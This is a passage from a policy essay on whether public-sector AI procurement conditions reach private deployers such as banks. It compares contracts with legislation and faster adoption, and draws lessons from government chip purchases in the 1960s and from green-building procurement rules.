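So far h has been a loss, but a condition could also make the product more attractive to private customers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think that uncertainty about risk is a major reason why large companies hold back from AI. They write the value of an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ,

where E is the expected return, σ measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose that a bank expects to save 100 with a fraud model, with σ at 40 and λ at 0.5. The model is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to the bank. If published test results and good logs cut σ to 20, it is worth 90, and the vendor may be able to raise its price.

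In that case h is negative, so a single product always beats a separate version, and agencies and banks want the same thing. But then the vendor should have made the change already. If h is −30 and F is 20, it gains 10 without selling anything to a government. Moreira Tomei and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that disclosures are most useful in a standard form. A bank learns little from one vendor's test results if it can't compare them with a rival's. No vendor can create a common format alone, but a large public customer could require one.

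Better information can also put customers off. Moreira Tomei and colleagues allow for buyers who know little about a technology and are too relaxed about its risks, as can happen when it is hyped. If honest test results raised the bank's λ from 0.25 to 0.5, with σ still at 40, the value of the fraud model would fall from 90 to 80. The vendor would then have good reason to show the results only to the agency that demanded them. The product channel is therefore least likely to reach banks that are too relaxed about the risks, which are the ones that most need to see the results.

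Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect the public. They also note that strict purchasing standards can keep out smaller suppliers. In the model, this means F is too high for a company with few public sales.

### Conditions on products and conditions on use

The model applies only to conditions that a vendor can meet by itself, such as providing a log. Once engineers have written the code, the software can record each input and output and the version of the AI model that produced the output, whether the customer is an agency or a bank. Providing the log to another customer costs little beyond storage.

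Notice of model changes can reach private customers in the same way. Kim and Kesari want vendors to give agencies a fact sheet covering matters such as training data, test results and known limitations, and to update it whenever they retrain the model. The vendor can then send the sheet to private customers at almost no cost, and a bank that receives it can test the new model before relying on it.

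Sending the notice only to public customers would be almost as cheap as sending it to all customers, so V is also low. Whether banks receive it depends on whether the vendor sees any harm in telling them. Promises about data are harder to extend to private customers. A vendor can add a paragraph to its government contracts promising not to train commercial models on agency data, but if private customers' data is valuable to it, it has good reason to leave that paragraph out of their contracts.

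Human review and appeals are conditions on how a system is used, and they depend on people who work for the deployer. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues give the example of a face-matching system that fails to recognise a genuine applicant, who then needs a staffed contact centre to prove who they are. Whoever provides the service bears that expense for as long as the system runs. An agency can pay for its own contact centre or make its contractor run one, but customers of a bank that uses the same system can't use that centre.

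A vendor could try to pass such a duty on by writing it into every licence. It would then have to check whether each bank heard appeals, and would risk losing customers to a rival that didn't require them. Responsibility can be unclear even between an agency and its vendor. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found no consistent practice on which of them must put things right when an AI system harms someone.

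Some product features make careful use easier. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend "contestable design", in which a system shows its users the value judgements built into it and gives them ways to intervene. A vendor might build a screen that explains why an application got a high fraud score and lets an employee override it. If the vendor includes the screen in the product it sells to both agencies and firms, a bank that buys the product gets it too. But the bank still decides whether employees may override the score, how many minutes they have for each case, and whether a rejected applicant can reach them. To change those decisions, someone has to persuade the bank or bind it by law.

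## The case for legislating instead, and the case for adopting faster

A law could require a bank to hear appeals from rejected applicants, whoever supplied its software. Some people think governments should pass such laws instead of asking purchasing officers to do a regulator's work. Others also doubt that cautious agencies can lead private firms, because they think these agencies use too little AI to teach anyone about it.

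### A contract binds only those who sign it

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the United States increasingly governs military AI through "regulation by contract". A contract binds only its parties, who can write it in private and change it whenever they agree, whereas a legislature debates a statute in public, and the statute binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it.

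One of Tillipman's examples is the agreement that OpenAI announced with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with OpenAI's rival Anthropic over limits on military use. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated it in a few days. OpenAI disclosed some of the terms but not the full text, and didn't say what kind of contract it was, although some kinds fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. After employees and users protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new terms on social media. One of them forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. She points out that, without a definition of "intentionally", officials could treat information about particular Americans as a by-product of some other task. Public pressure changed this contract, but no formal review took place.

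Part of her argument concerns vendors that want to restrict the government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that disagrees with an agency must usually keep working and seek money later. This matters less when an agency demands a decision log, because the government has the stronger legal position and can end the contract if the vendor doesn't deliver the log. But if agency officials lose interest in the log, neither the bank nor the applicants whose cases it records can usually enforce the contract, because they didn't sign it.

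Agencies also have trouble using contracts to bind companies further up the supply chain. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), Tillipman imagines a small company that sells agencies a document tool built on Anthropic's model, Claude. A clause that GSA proposed in March 2026 would have made the small company responsible for Anthropic's compliance, although the company might have no practical way to check it. A statute could put the duty on Anthropic directly.

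Some contracts are harder to change than she suggests. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised theirs within days, but Kim and Kesari found that states have little chance to renegotiate their AI contracts, which last seven years on average. The government and the vendor can quickly drop a safeguard that both find inconvenient, but one that nobody asked for at the start may stay missing for years.

### Whether buyers can act as regulators

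Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can regulate AI even when they try. *AI regulation by contract*, his evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry that began in 2022, lists what they would need: clear obligations to put in the contract, effective ways to enforce them, and officials with the skill to write, monitor and enforce them. He thought Britain's approach met none of these requirements.

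Under the British government's guidelines, a council buying a benefits tool was expected to look for flaws and bias in its data before approaching vendors, and to assess the tool's likely impact at the start. The guidelines gave little detail on how to do the assessment. A council without data scientists could hire outside experts through a government scheme with a planned value of £200 million over 42 months, up from £90 million in the first announcement. But consultants leave with much of what they learn, and some of the companies that advise on AI also build it.

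A forum of UK digital regulators has since acknowledged that buyers can lack the expertise to scrutinise the systems they purchase, and that vendors may limit what they tell buyers (Sanchez-Graells, *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*).

Hiring more experts would not make purchasing teams independent. A purchasing team normally works for the department that wants the software, and regulation by contract also requires the team to restrain that department. In *Regulating public and private interactions in public sector digitalisation through procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls this a structural conflict of interest. The conflict is worse when the team sits inside the department, because the team's own managers want the software.

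The team may even take its rules from the company it is meant to control. Orla Lynskey explains how in a review of Sanchez-Graells's article *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for the law journal Jotwell. A buyer's contract requires a system to be fair, but no public authority has explained in detail what fairness requires. The vendor then applies an industry standard or, if there isn't one, its own preferences. Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulatory tunnelling".

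The Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024) compares buying AI with buying toys for a school. Nobody expects the school to test the paint, because toys have already gone through standard tests and certification. Testing and certification for AI are less settled, and would be harder to establish because the risks of an AI system depend on how people use it, whereas a laboratory can find out whether a paint is safe for toys in general. Independent audits may not solve the problem, because buyers would have to judge their quality. The same problem affects the supplier channel, in which banks hire auditors who first worked for agencies.

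In the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent "AI in the Public Sector Authority". It would vet industry standards before public buyers relied on them, write its own where none were suitable, and license public uses of AI before deployment. The authority might struggle to hire experts and resist lobbying, but Sanchez-Graells answers that any public buyer trying to do the same job would face the same problems. He is probably right that one expert authority would do it better than hundreds of separate councils.

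However, his proposal wouldn't regulate the bank. The authority would control what public bodies use and what their vendors must provide, so the bank would benefit only if the vendor sold it the same product. To make the bank hear appeals, a legislature would need to pass a different law.

A United Nations working group on business and human rights has recommended that states make it mandatory for both governments and businesses to investigate AI's effects on human rights before buying or using it. Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* summarises the group's 2025 finding that both were largely buying and using AI without doing so.

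### What contracts can do while legislation stalls

Defenders of purchasing can reply that agencies are buying AI anyway, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives. GSA published its draft clause in March, invited public comments, and released a heavily revised version by June. Officials can therefore write contract terms in public and correct them quickly, although this clause was still a proposal in August.

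Tillipman considers this reply in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026). She praises the revision and expects other agencies to use the clause as a template, which would extend its effects beyond a single deal. But she rejects purchasing as a substitute for legislation, and she thinks people underestimate how precise a contract must be. The revised clause limits what vendors may do with information about how agencies use their systems, but it doesn't define a phrase that helps determine which information is covered. The vendor has to decide that first, inside its own systems, and GSA may never learn that it made a decision GSA could question.

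The reply works well for the government's own AI, where a decent clause this year is better than a statute that may never pass. It is weaker for private use, because the bank's applicants benefit from a clause adopted quickly only if the vendor passes its benefits on.

Relying on contracts could also make legislation less likely. Sanchez-Graells suggests that giving buyers a regulatory role could be a way to postpone decisions about who should regulate AI. He would keep contract terms, but wants a law to set minimum requirements, with detailed official guidance, so that buyers can simply refer to them in their contracts.

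### Laws and promises that reach private AI

The EU's AI Act applies to public bodies and private companies alike. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI for scoring borrowers and screening job applicants as high-risk. A bank that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. If the bank uses it to score borrowers, it must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights before first use. These duties fall on the bank as the system's user, and a public agency's contract with a vendor can't impose them. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

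The high-risk list also leaves out AI that detects financial fraud and biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and both exceptions matter for the bank's identity check. A bank that uses the Socure model to open accounts could therefore largely escape the European high-risk duties, even though a US agency would have to presume the same model high-impact when it controls access to benefits.

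A statute does not necessarily end the dependence on industry either. In *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the AI Act on much the same grounds as regulation by contract, because he thinks both expose the public sector to capture by commercial interests.

American proposals focus on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, the bill would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that a draft circulated in June would not directly cover most deployers. A bank that only uses an advanced model would have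 few duties under such a law.

The White House has obtained promises from developers without a purchase or a law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: developers should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

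Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to set up its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

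The accord could help banks indirectly by making the models safer and creating work for auditors. But the risks it lists include hacking and biological and chemical threats, so even full compliance might do little to help someone wrongly rejected by a bank's fraud check.

| Measure | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the bank's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Vendors and deployers, public and private | Law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Direct for credit scoring, but not for most fraud and identity checks |
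| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Bill | Indirect |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | Indirect |
| US agency's contract clause | The vendor that signs | Binding while the contract lasts | Only through changes to a shared product |

An American bank must obey existing laws, such as those on lending, though none of the three American measures in the table would make it test a fraud model or hear an appeal. Advocates of legislation are right that only a law can reliably impose these duties, but the federal bills described here wouldn't impose them either.

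### The case for adopting faster

Tillipman traces the American push for speed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By her account, the government spent the next eight months telling agencies to adopt AI faster and leave governance for later. The bluntest statement came in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Tillipman is a critic of this approach, however, and Vought's rules for civilian agencies call for speed but also set seven minimum safeguards.

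The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues for speed in more detail in *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* (2024). It thinks public buyers' caution is delaying progress and often raising costs without reducing risk. Buyers prefer familiar suppliers because they seem safe, and can then become dependent on them. Only 14 percent of what central government spent through its main purchasing service in 2022–23 went to small and medium-sized companies.

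Delay also keeps better services from the public. The Institute estimates that AI could make Britain's public sector £40 billion a year more productive, but says this depends on a new way of buying AI that tolerates more risk. If the estimate were right and the gains were available immediately, a six-month delay would cost £20 billion.

Supporters of faster adoption also think agencies need experience before they can set a useful standard. An official who has never run a benefits tool may know to ask for a decision log, but not which details a caseworker needs to explain a refusal. The Institute cites healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, as an example of learning too late. Contractors built the whole project with too little testing and feedback, and the website failed to meet basic needs. The Institute thinks early releases would have exposed many of the faults in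 time to fix them.

The Institute wants an Advanced Procurement Agency to bring new technology into government more quickly, with simpler purchasing and looser requirements for vendors. Sanchez-Graells would also create a new public body, but its job would be to license AI before use.

Others argue that a government that barely uses AI can't expect companies to follow it. In a collection from the British Chambers of Commerce, Ed de Minckwitz of the software company ServiceNow says the state should transform its own systems and become a proving ground for AI, rather than just encourage businesses to adopt it. Stephen Kelly, chief executive of the software company Cirata, wants British organisations and the government to buy more confidently so that innovative companies have customers. Both men work for companies that could gain from more public spending on technology. They may still be right,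 but Kelly's argument mainly supports buying more, which wouldn't necessarily make anyone's use of AI more responsible.

The claim about authority is also weaker than it sounds. Identity companies met the federal IAL2 standard well before the government's own Login.gov did. NIST, which wrote the standard, had technical expertise, and public agencies provided a market for services that met it. An agency that wants a bank to copy its appeals process may find it harder to persuade the bank if it has no experience running that process, since the bank will want to know what it costs and whether it works.

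### Whether staged use teaches enough

Agencies can get experience without launching a system for everyone. Vought lets them run limited pilots without all of his safeguards. Sanchez-Graells would first require approval for every public AI project, then exempt uses that officials understood well and public bodies that had proved their skill. Even the Tony Blair Institute recommends testing early and often to avoid another failure like healthcare.gov. The disagreement is partly about how much an agency must learn before expanding a system, and who decides when it has learned enough.

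Suppose a hypothetical benefits tool saves £10 million a year but has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the agency uses a flawed tool for every applicant, the tool does £60 million of harm before anyone stops it. The agency could launch the tool for everyone now, wait six months and then launch it, or try it on a tenth of applicants for six months. A trial that reveals the flaw limits the harm to £6 million. Savings after the first six months are the same in each case, so the table leaves them out.

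| Choice (£ million) | Savings in first six months | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for everyone now | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| Wait six months, then launch | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Trial that would reveal any flaw | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Trial that reveals nothing | 0.5 | 12 | −11.5 |

Waiting is the worst choice, because the agency loses the savings and still launches an untested tool. A good trial is by far the best, but one from which the agency learns nothing is almost as bad as waiting. To be better than an immediate launch, a trial must have at least about a 42 percent chance of revealing a flaw if the tool has one. For low-risk tools, launching at once can be better than a trial. If the flaw could do only £10 million of harm, an immediate launch would have a balance of 3, compared with 0.3 for even a perfect trial.

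British experience suggests that pilots often teach government less than they could. As Sanchez-Graells reports, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that the government had no systematic way to collect lessons from its pilots, and few examples of successful adoption at scale. The National Audit Office found that the government had too few people with the skills to buy digital technology. Sanchez-Graells concludes that buying AI faster would now be "a very bad idea", because it would make these problems worse and some of the results would be very expensive to undo.

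This is a good argument against a general rush, but waiting won't fix the problem by itself. An agency that records what went wrong in a trial, keeps the staff who ran it and publishes the results gains the experience that supporters of faster adoption want it to have, and a bank can use the published results too.

### The facts that would decide between the views

Tillipman, Sanchez-Graells and the Tony Blair Institute all think that public bodies lack the expertise to buy AI well. They disagree about the remedy, and evidence on how agencies learn could help settle that. If agencies that use more AI write better contracts and catch more faults, that would support adopting faster. But if most of the knowledge ends up with vendors and consultants, more use could leave agencies more dependent on them.

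The choice between purchasing and law depends partly on what causes most of the harm to a bank's customers. Purchasing could prevent harm from faults in the product, such as a model that misreads certain faces, provided that vendors also apply public agencies' conditions to the products they sell to private customers. If most of the harm comes from how banks use the product, either banks must imitate agencies or a legislature must bind them. Imitation requires agencies to follow their own rules in public and firms to find the results worth copying.

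The history of past contract clauses could show whether contracts lead to legislation or take its place. If lawmakers later adopt terms that agencies have tested, supporters of purchasing and supporters of law have little reason to disagree. Tillipman's objection becomes much stronger if lawmakers instead cite those terms as a reason not to regulate private firms.

Timing affects all four views. If banks settle how they use AI before agencies have anything to publish, the agencies' caution will come too late to guide them, and the European duties due in December 2027 may also come too late. Agencies that adopted AI faster could publish sooner, but only if they measured the results.

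## How government purchases built the market for integrated circuits and later lost influence over it

Integrated circuits are the best-known case of public purchases building a market that private customers later took over. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of material, usually silicon. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37 percent by value, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was struggling to get the chips it wanted.

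The armed forces wanted chips because their equipment kept breaking down. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official account from about 1965, shows that the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the older B-17. Every part and every joint between parts could fail. According to Slomovic's (1988) *Anteing Up*, a history of the government's role in the industry, a 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment didn't work properly because of faulty vacuum tubes. Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but engineers used so many of them that the joints became a serious weakness. A chip replaced many of those joints.

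Private companies were less interested. IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, and it decided against using chips in its new 360 series of computers.

### Two decisions in 1962

NASA had hired a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Eldon Hall, who led the work, had arranged in 1959 for the Navy to buy 64 chips from Texas Instruments for a missile computer, at $1,000 each. Texas Instruments made them by hand and took until 1962 to deliver them.

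Fairchild Semiconductor had meanwhile found a way to make chips in batches. According to EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* (2024), Hall's laboratory bought 100 chips from Fairchild in February 1962 at $43.50 each and 200 more in April at $29.10 each. The first order arrived within days. In December Hall recommended that the Apollo computer use chips, and NASA quickly agreed. Rival computer companies objected that nobody had shown chips to be reliable (Laws, *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, 2019).

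The Air Force also chose chips for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Electronics World (1965) reported that November that the missile's guidance contractor had so far bought $16 million worth of chips, equal to about a fifth of the industry's 1965 shipments.

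The table uses Slomovic's figures for the market as a whole, with private purchases worked out by subtraction:

| Year | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Private purchases ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 | 228 |
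| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 | 312 |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates by the economist John Tilton, and they may be too high. Electronics World, using industry figures, put the military share of sales in 1964 at about 65 percent. On either estimate, the government was by far the largest customer. Its purchases more than tripled between 1964 and 1968, but its share fell because private purchases rose from $6 million to $197 million.

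### How early orders made chips cheaper

Chip makers learned by producing. Each time a maker doubled the total number of early semiconductor devices it had produced, its costs fell by 20 to 30 percent, according to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, who takes the estimate from Tilton. As a formula,

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ, with r between 0.2 and 0.3.

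Suppose a chip costs $40 to make when a company has produced 10,000. After the company's total output doubles five times, to 320,000, the chip costs about $7 to $13 to make. If the government buys most of those 320,000 chips, a private customer who would never have paid $40 can start buying at the lower price.

Much of the learning at Fairchild was about yield, the share of chips that work. In 1963 Apollo took 60 percent of US chip production, according to Laws (EEJournal says 40 percent "at one point"), and Fairchild couldn't keep up. A technician named Ed Porter suggested growing special layers of silicon on the wafer, a method the industry had recently developed for transistors. Yields rose more than 25-fold. Fairchild went on to supply most of the nearly 200,000 chips for the first version of the Apollo computer, at an average of $20 to $30.

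That was not much less than Hall had paid in April 1962, but high prices for early units gave companies a reason to enter the business. The military had done the same for transistors, paying about four times the civilian price in the late 1950s, according to Langlois and Steinmueller in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. The government also paid suppliers in stages, which gave them cash before they had finished the work. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize, since it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money developing a chip that the military might buy.

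Hall's laboratory also examined the chips that failed its tests and told the manufacturer what had gone wrong. The manufacturer tried to correct the fault and sent new chips, and the two repeated this until they had dealt with the most obvious problems.

The military spread this knowledge between companies by requiring a "second source", another American company able to make an interchangeable chip in case the original supplier failed to deliver. The original supplier had to give a competitor its design and enough information about its process to make the copy work. Small companies often welcomed this, because customers were more willing to buy a new chip if a larger company also made it. A company with a design could still fail to deliver on time. When Hall ordered chips from five other manufacturers that were developing their own versions of Fairchild's, only Transitron met the deadline.

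Some military requirements also improved what private customers bought. The armed forces needed transistors that worked over a wide range of temperatures, which favoured silicon over germanium, the cheaper material used in most consumer products. Langlois and Steinmueller show that the average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 in 1957 to $0.86 in 1965. Silicon was also the better material for chips. The product channel worked about as well as it can here, since private customers got the more robust material without asking for it.

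### The main inventions were private

The government was much better at buying chips than at choosing the research that would lead to them. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defence-sponsored projects. Jack Kilby built the first working chip at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different way to shrink electronics, and Kilby's chip didn't fit any of them. The Army alone spent $26 million on its approach between 1957 and 1963.

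Langlois and Steinmueller argue that military demand did more for the industry than military research funding. Their argument is more convincing than Air Force Systems Command's official account, which credits the birth of the integrated circuit largely to wise direction by the Pentagon and good management by the Air Force, with a "spirited response" from industry. The Air Force did give Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop Kilby's idea after he had demonstrated it, when most private customers were sceptical. But Fairchild developed its batch process privately, and that process made obsolete most of the transistor production lines that the military had helped pay for.

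It is hard to say how much later cheap chips would have arrived without government purchases. EEJournal suggests a delay of up to ten years. Slomovic considers the possibility of a delay of only a few years, because telephone exchanges and larger computers would eventually have needed something similar. By either estimate, private firms got cheap chips sooner because NASA and the Air Force bought chips when they were still expensive.

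### Private customers take over

By the mid-1960s the computer company Burroughs planned to buy 20 million chips of a new type from Fairchild for a single series of machines, while the second version of the Apollo computer needed about 800,000 chips in total. Laws reports that the leading manufacturers, already short of capacity, became less interested in meeting Apollo's exacting demands. Most of Apollo's 800,000 chips came from Philco, a Ford subsidiary that wanted to get back into semiconductors and agreed to set up a dedicated production line.

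The government as a whole still bought 72 percent of chips in 1965, but that share was a poor guide to how eager Fairchild was to serve Apollo. Manufacturers cared about future sales, and most of the growth was going to come from private customers.

Over the following decade the government's overall position weakened too. The military and aerospace share of US semiconductor sales fell from 50 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1979, excluding companies such as IBM that made chips for themselves. The government's purchases of semiconductors rose from $258 million in 1960 to $536 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation, but its share fell from 48 to 12 percent.

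The military was also difficult to supply, and its orders were hard to predict. It wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, had its own detailed reliability programme, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. By the 1970s military chips often performed worse than commercial ones, although they coped better with heat and vibration. Mowery notes that by then technology had begun to flow from civilian products to military ones rather than the reverse.

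### The Pentagon tries to regain influence

Around 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, or VHSIC, to get advanced chips designed for weapons. Norman Augustine, who chaired the Defense Science Board, called it one of the Pentagon's two or three most important technology programmes when he submitted the board's *Final Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits*. The Pentagon planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) later wrote that VHSIC had absorbed almost all of the Pentagon's research money for silicon chips in the 1980s.

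The Pentagon preferred to give VHSIC contracts to defence electronics companies, which it thought were more likely to put the new chips into weapons, and encouraged them to work with commercial chip makers. Intel refused from the beginning to take part. Slomovic reports that Intel and another large manufacturer, Advanced Micro Devices, worried about security restrictions. The Pentagon didn't want the Soviet Union to copy the technology, so it limited what companies could sell commercially. By 1988 Intel was about to introduce the 80486, a chip with more than a million transistors, which it had developed without VHSIC money.

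The companies that did take part in VHSIC had invested about $300 million of their own money. They wanted to sell the results to private customers and resisted sharing them with rivals. IBM combined its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the Pentagon couldn't force it to hand over. In the 1960s, by contrast, chip makers had agreed to let rivals make their designs (second-sourcing) to win military business, and many had benefited from it.

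All six contractors in the first main phase delivered working systems, most of them some months late, but few weapons used them. In 1988 the Pentagon was supplying only one system with the new chips, the F-111D aircraft. The contractors blamed weapons managers, who were reluctant to risk an untried technology that still cost more than older chips.

The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) is more favourable to the programme, saying that its products had "steadily found their way" into defence systems and commercial industry. The chips may well have gone into more weapons after 1988, but the office was judging its own work. Mowery concludes that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives and that this failure showed how little influence the government had in a market dominated by commercial products.

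The government probably lost influence mainly because its share of the market shrank, but its needs also diverged from those of commercial buyers. In the early 1960s NASA wanted small, reliable chips, and so did computer makers once the price fell. Twenty years later the Pentagon was asking for specialised chips and restricting their sale to anyone else. Even a large customer would have struggled to influence the market on those terms, and the military by then made up less than a tenth of it. Agencies that buy only a small part of the AI sold today could face the same difficulty.

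By the late 1980s the government had become mainly a funder. It agreed to pay about half the budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium founded in 1987 by 14 American chip companies, partly because government advisers argued that military purchases could no longer sustain the industry. The funding was meant to benefit commercial products directly.

### Buying early and testing strictly

In 1962 integrated circuits were unproven. NASA chose them before any had flown in space, and it would have had little effect on the market if it had waited for private companies to prove that they worked. This counts against the idea that a government leads private firms by holding back from new technology.

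But Hall was very careful about which chips he used. *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) describes the procedure. The laboratory first assessed each manufacturer and tested sample chips at and slightly beyond the conditions of use. Every batch from an approved manufacturer then went through electrical and environmental stress tests. Some faults were hard to detect, so a chip could pass every test and still fail later. The laboratory rejected a whole batch if too many of its chips failed, or if they failed in one of these hard-to-detect ways.

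Hall also designed the computer around a single, simple type of logic chip so that engineers could test very large numbers of identical parts. Laws estimates that, as a result, the computer used less than half of its transistors. NASA flew the first version on uncrewed missions before astronauts relied on the second. The computers flew on 14 missions without a failure.

Supporters of faster adoption can fairly cite Apollo, but it is an unusually favorable example. The Army also spent its $26 million on an unproven technology, and few people remember it. NASA had a deadline and no other design that would fit in the spacecraft, whereas a benefits agency can usually keep its existing process while it tests a new one. The astronauts had also volunteered to take the risk, which benefit applicants generally have not.

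Private customers got only some of what NASA paid for. They got cheaper chips from manufacturers that had learned to make them well, and the chips probably had fewer faults because manufacturers had corrected problems that Hall's team found. But the batch-by-batch testing covered only chips bought for Apollo, so a company that wanted the same assurance would have had to arrange its own tests.

By the 1980s the government had become much less willing to buy new technology early. Slomovic writes that officials had come to see new technologies and new companies as a sure way to exceed budgets and attract bad publicity, and she blames this for the slow uptake of VHSIC chips. Congress's auditors suggested that finishing and independently testing the first generation could get the chips into use sooner (GAO 1985). They also recommended against spending another $62.2 million on subsidies to put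 the chips into weapons. The Pentagon disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

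## When purchasing rules spread a standard to private buyers, and when they failed

NASA and the Air Force bought integrated circuits early, which made the chips cheaper and more reliable for private customers. Governments have also written standards into their own purchasing rules in the hope that private buyers would adopt them too, which is closer to what people now propose for AI. The best evidence that such rules can spread a standard comes from buildings.

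### Green buildings in California

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a building rating scheme that a non-profit started in 1998. A developer registers a project, earns points for features ranging from bike racks to cleaned-up industrial land, and receives a certificate at one of four levels. In the 2000s, some Californian cities began to require a green standard, usually LEED, for new municipal buildings. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied whether private developers in those cities then used LEED more. This is the green-building study that Coglianese and Lampmann relied on.

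The cities that adopted these rules were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the rest of California, so their private developers might have chosen LEED anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared each adopting city with others that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. This gave them 26 adopting cities and 180 controls. The two groups were also alike in income, education and solar installations, although Simcoe and Toffel hadn't matched on these. They left out the state's four largest cities, which had no good match, and seven cities that also imposed green rules on private developers.

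Each year with a policy was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations in the city, about 30 percent of the matched cities' average of 7.4 for the whole period from 2001 to 2008. Cities that had no policy but bordered one that did also gained 0.15 registrations a year, or 12 percent of their average. The neighbours' gain is an important check because a city that wants green buildings might quietly approve private ones faster, while the city next door has no such reason to do so.

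Architects, engineers and contractors can take an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals. Adopting cities gained 9.2 more of these professionals a year than their controls, or 22 percent of the average, but this result is significant only at the 10 percent level rather than the usual 5 percent. Neighbouring cities gained 0.7 a year, about 10 percent, and that result is significant at the 5 percent level.

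The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow the same cities before and after they adopted a policy. In that comparison, private registrations rose faster in adopting cities than in the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was significant in neighbouring cities, which were a larger group. But professionals in those cities had begun getting accredited at a faster rate before the policies took effect. Public debate about the coming rules could explain this, but so could another cause the matching missed. The effect looked a good deal larger in an earlier draft, which NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013) summarised.

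### Why private developers followed

Simcoe and Toffel considered three explanations. One was that a city's policy made developers aware of LEED or made it seem respectable. In that case, the policies should have had the most effect where people already wanted green buildings and only needed to hear about the standard. But the effect was generally no stronger in cities with more Priuses, more college-educated residents or more votes for environmental measures. The exception was that cities with many Priuses did respond more when Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations per new building. Awareness may have played some part, but the result is discouraging for people who hope that firms will follow government simply because it sets an example.

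Public orders might also have made green building cheaper, by letting local suppliers expand or by bringing in competitors. This effect should have been strongest in small markets, where suppliers have few customers and little competition. Simcoe and Toffel found no sign of this. If anything, the effect was somewhat larger in big cities.

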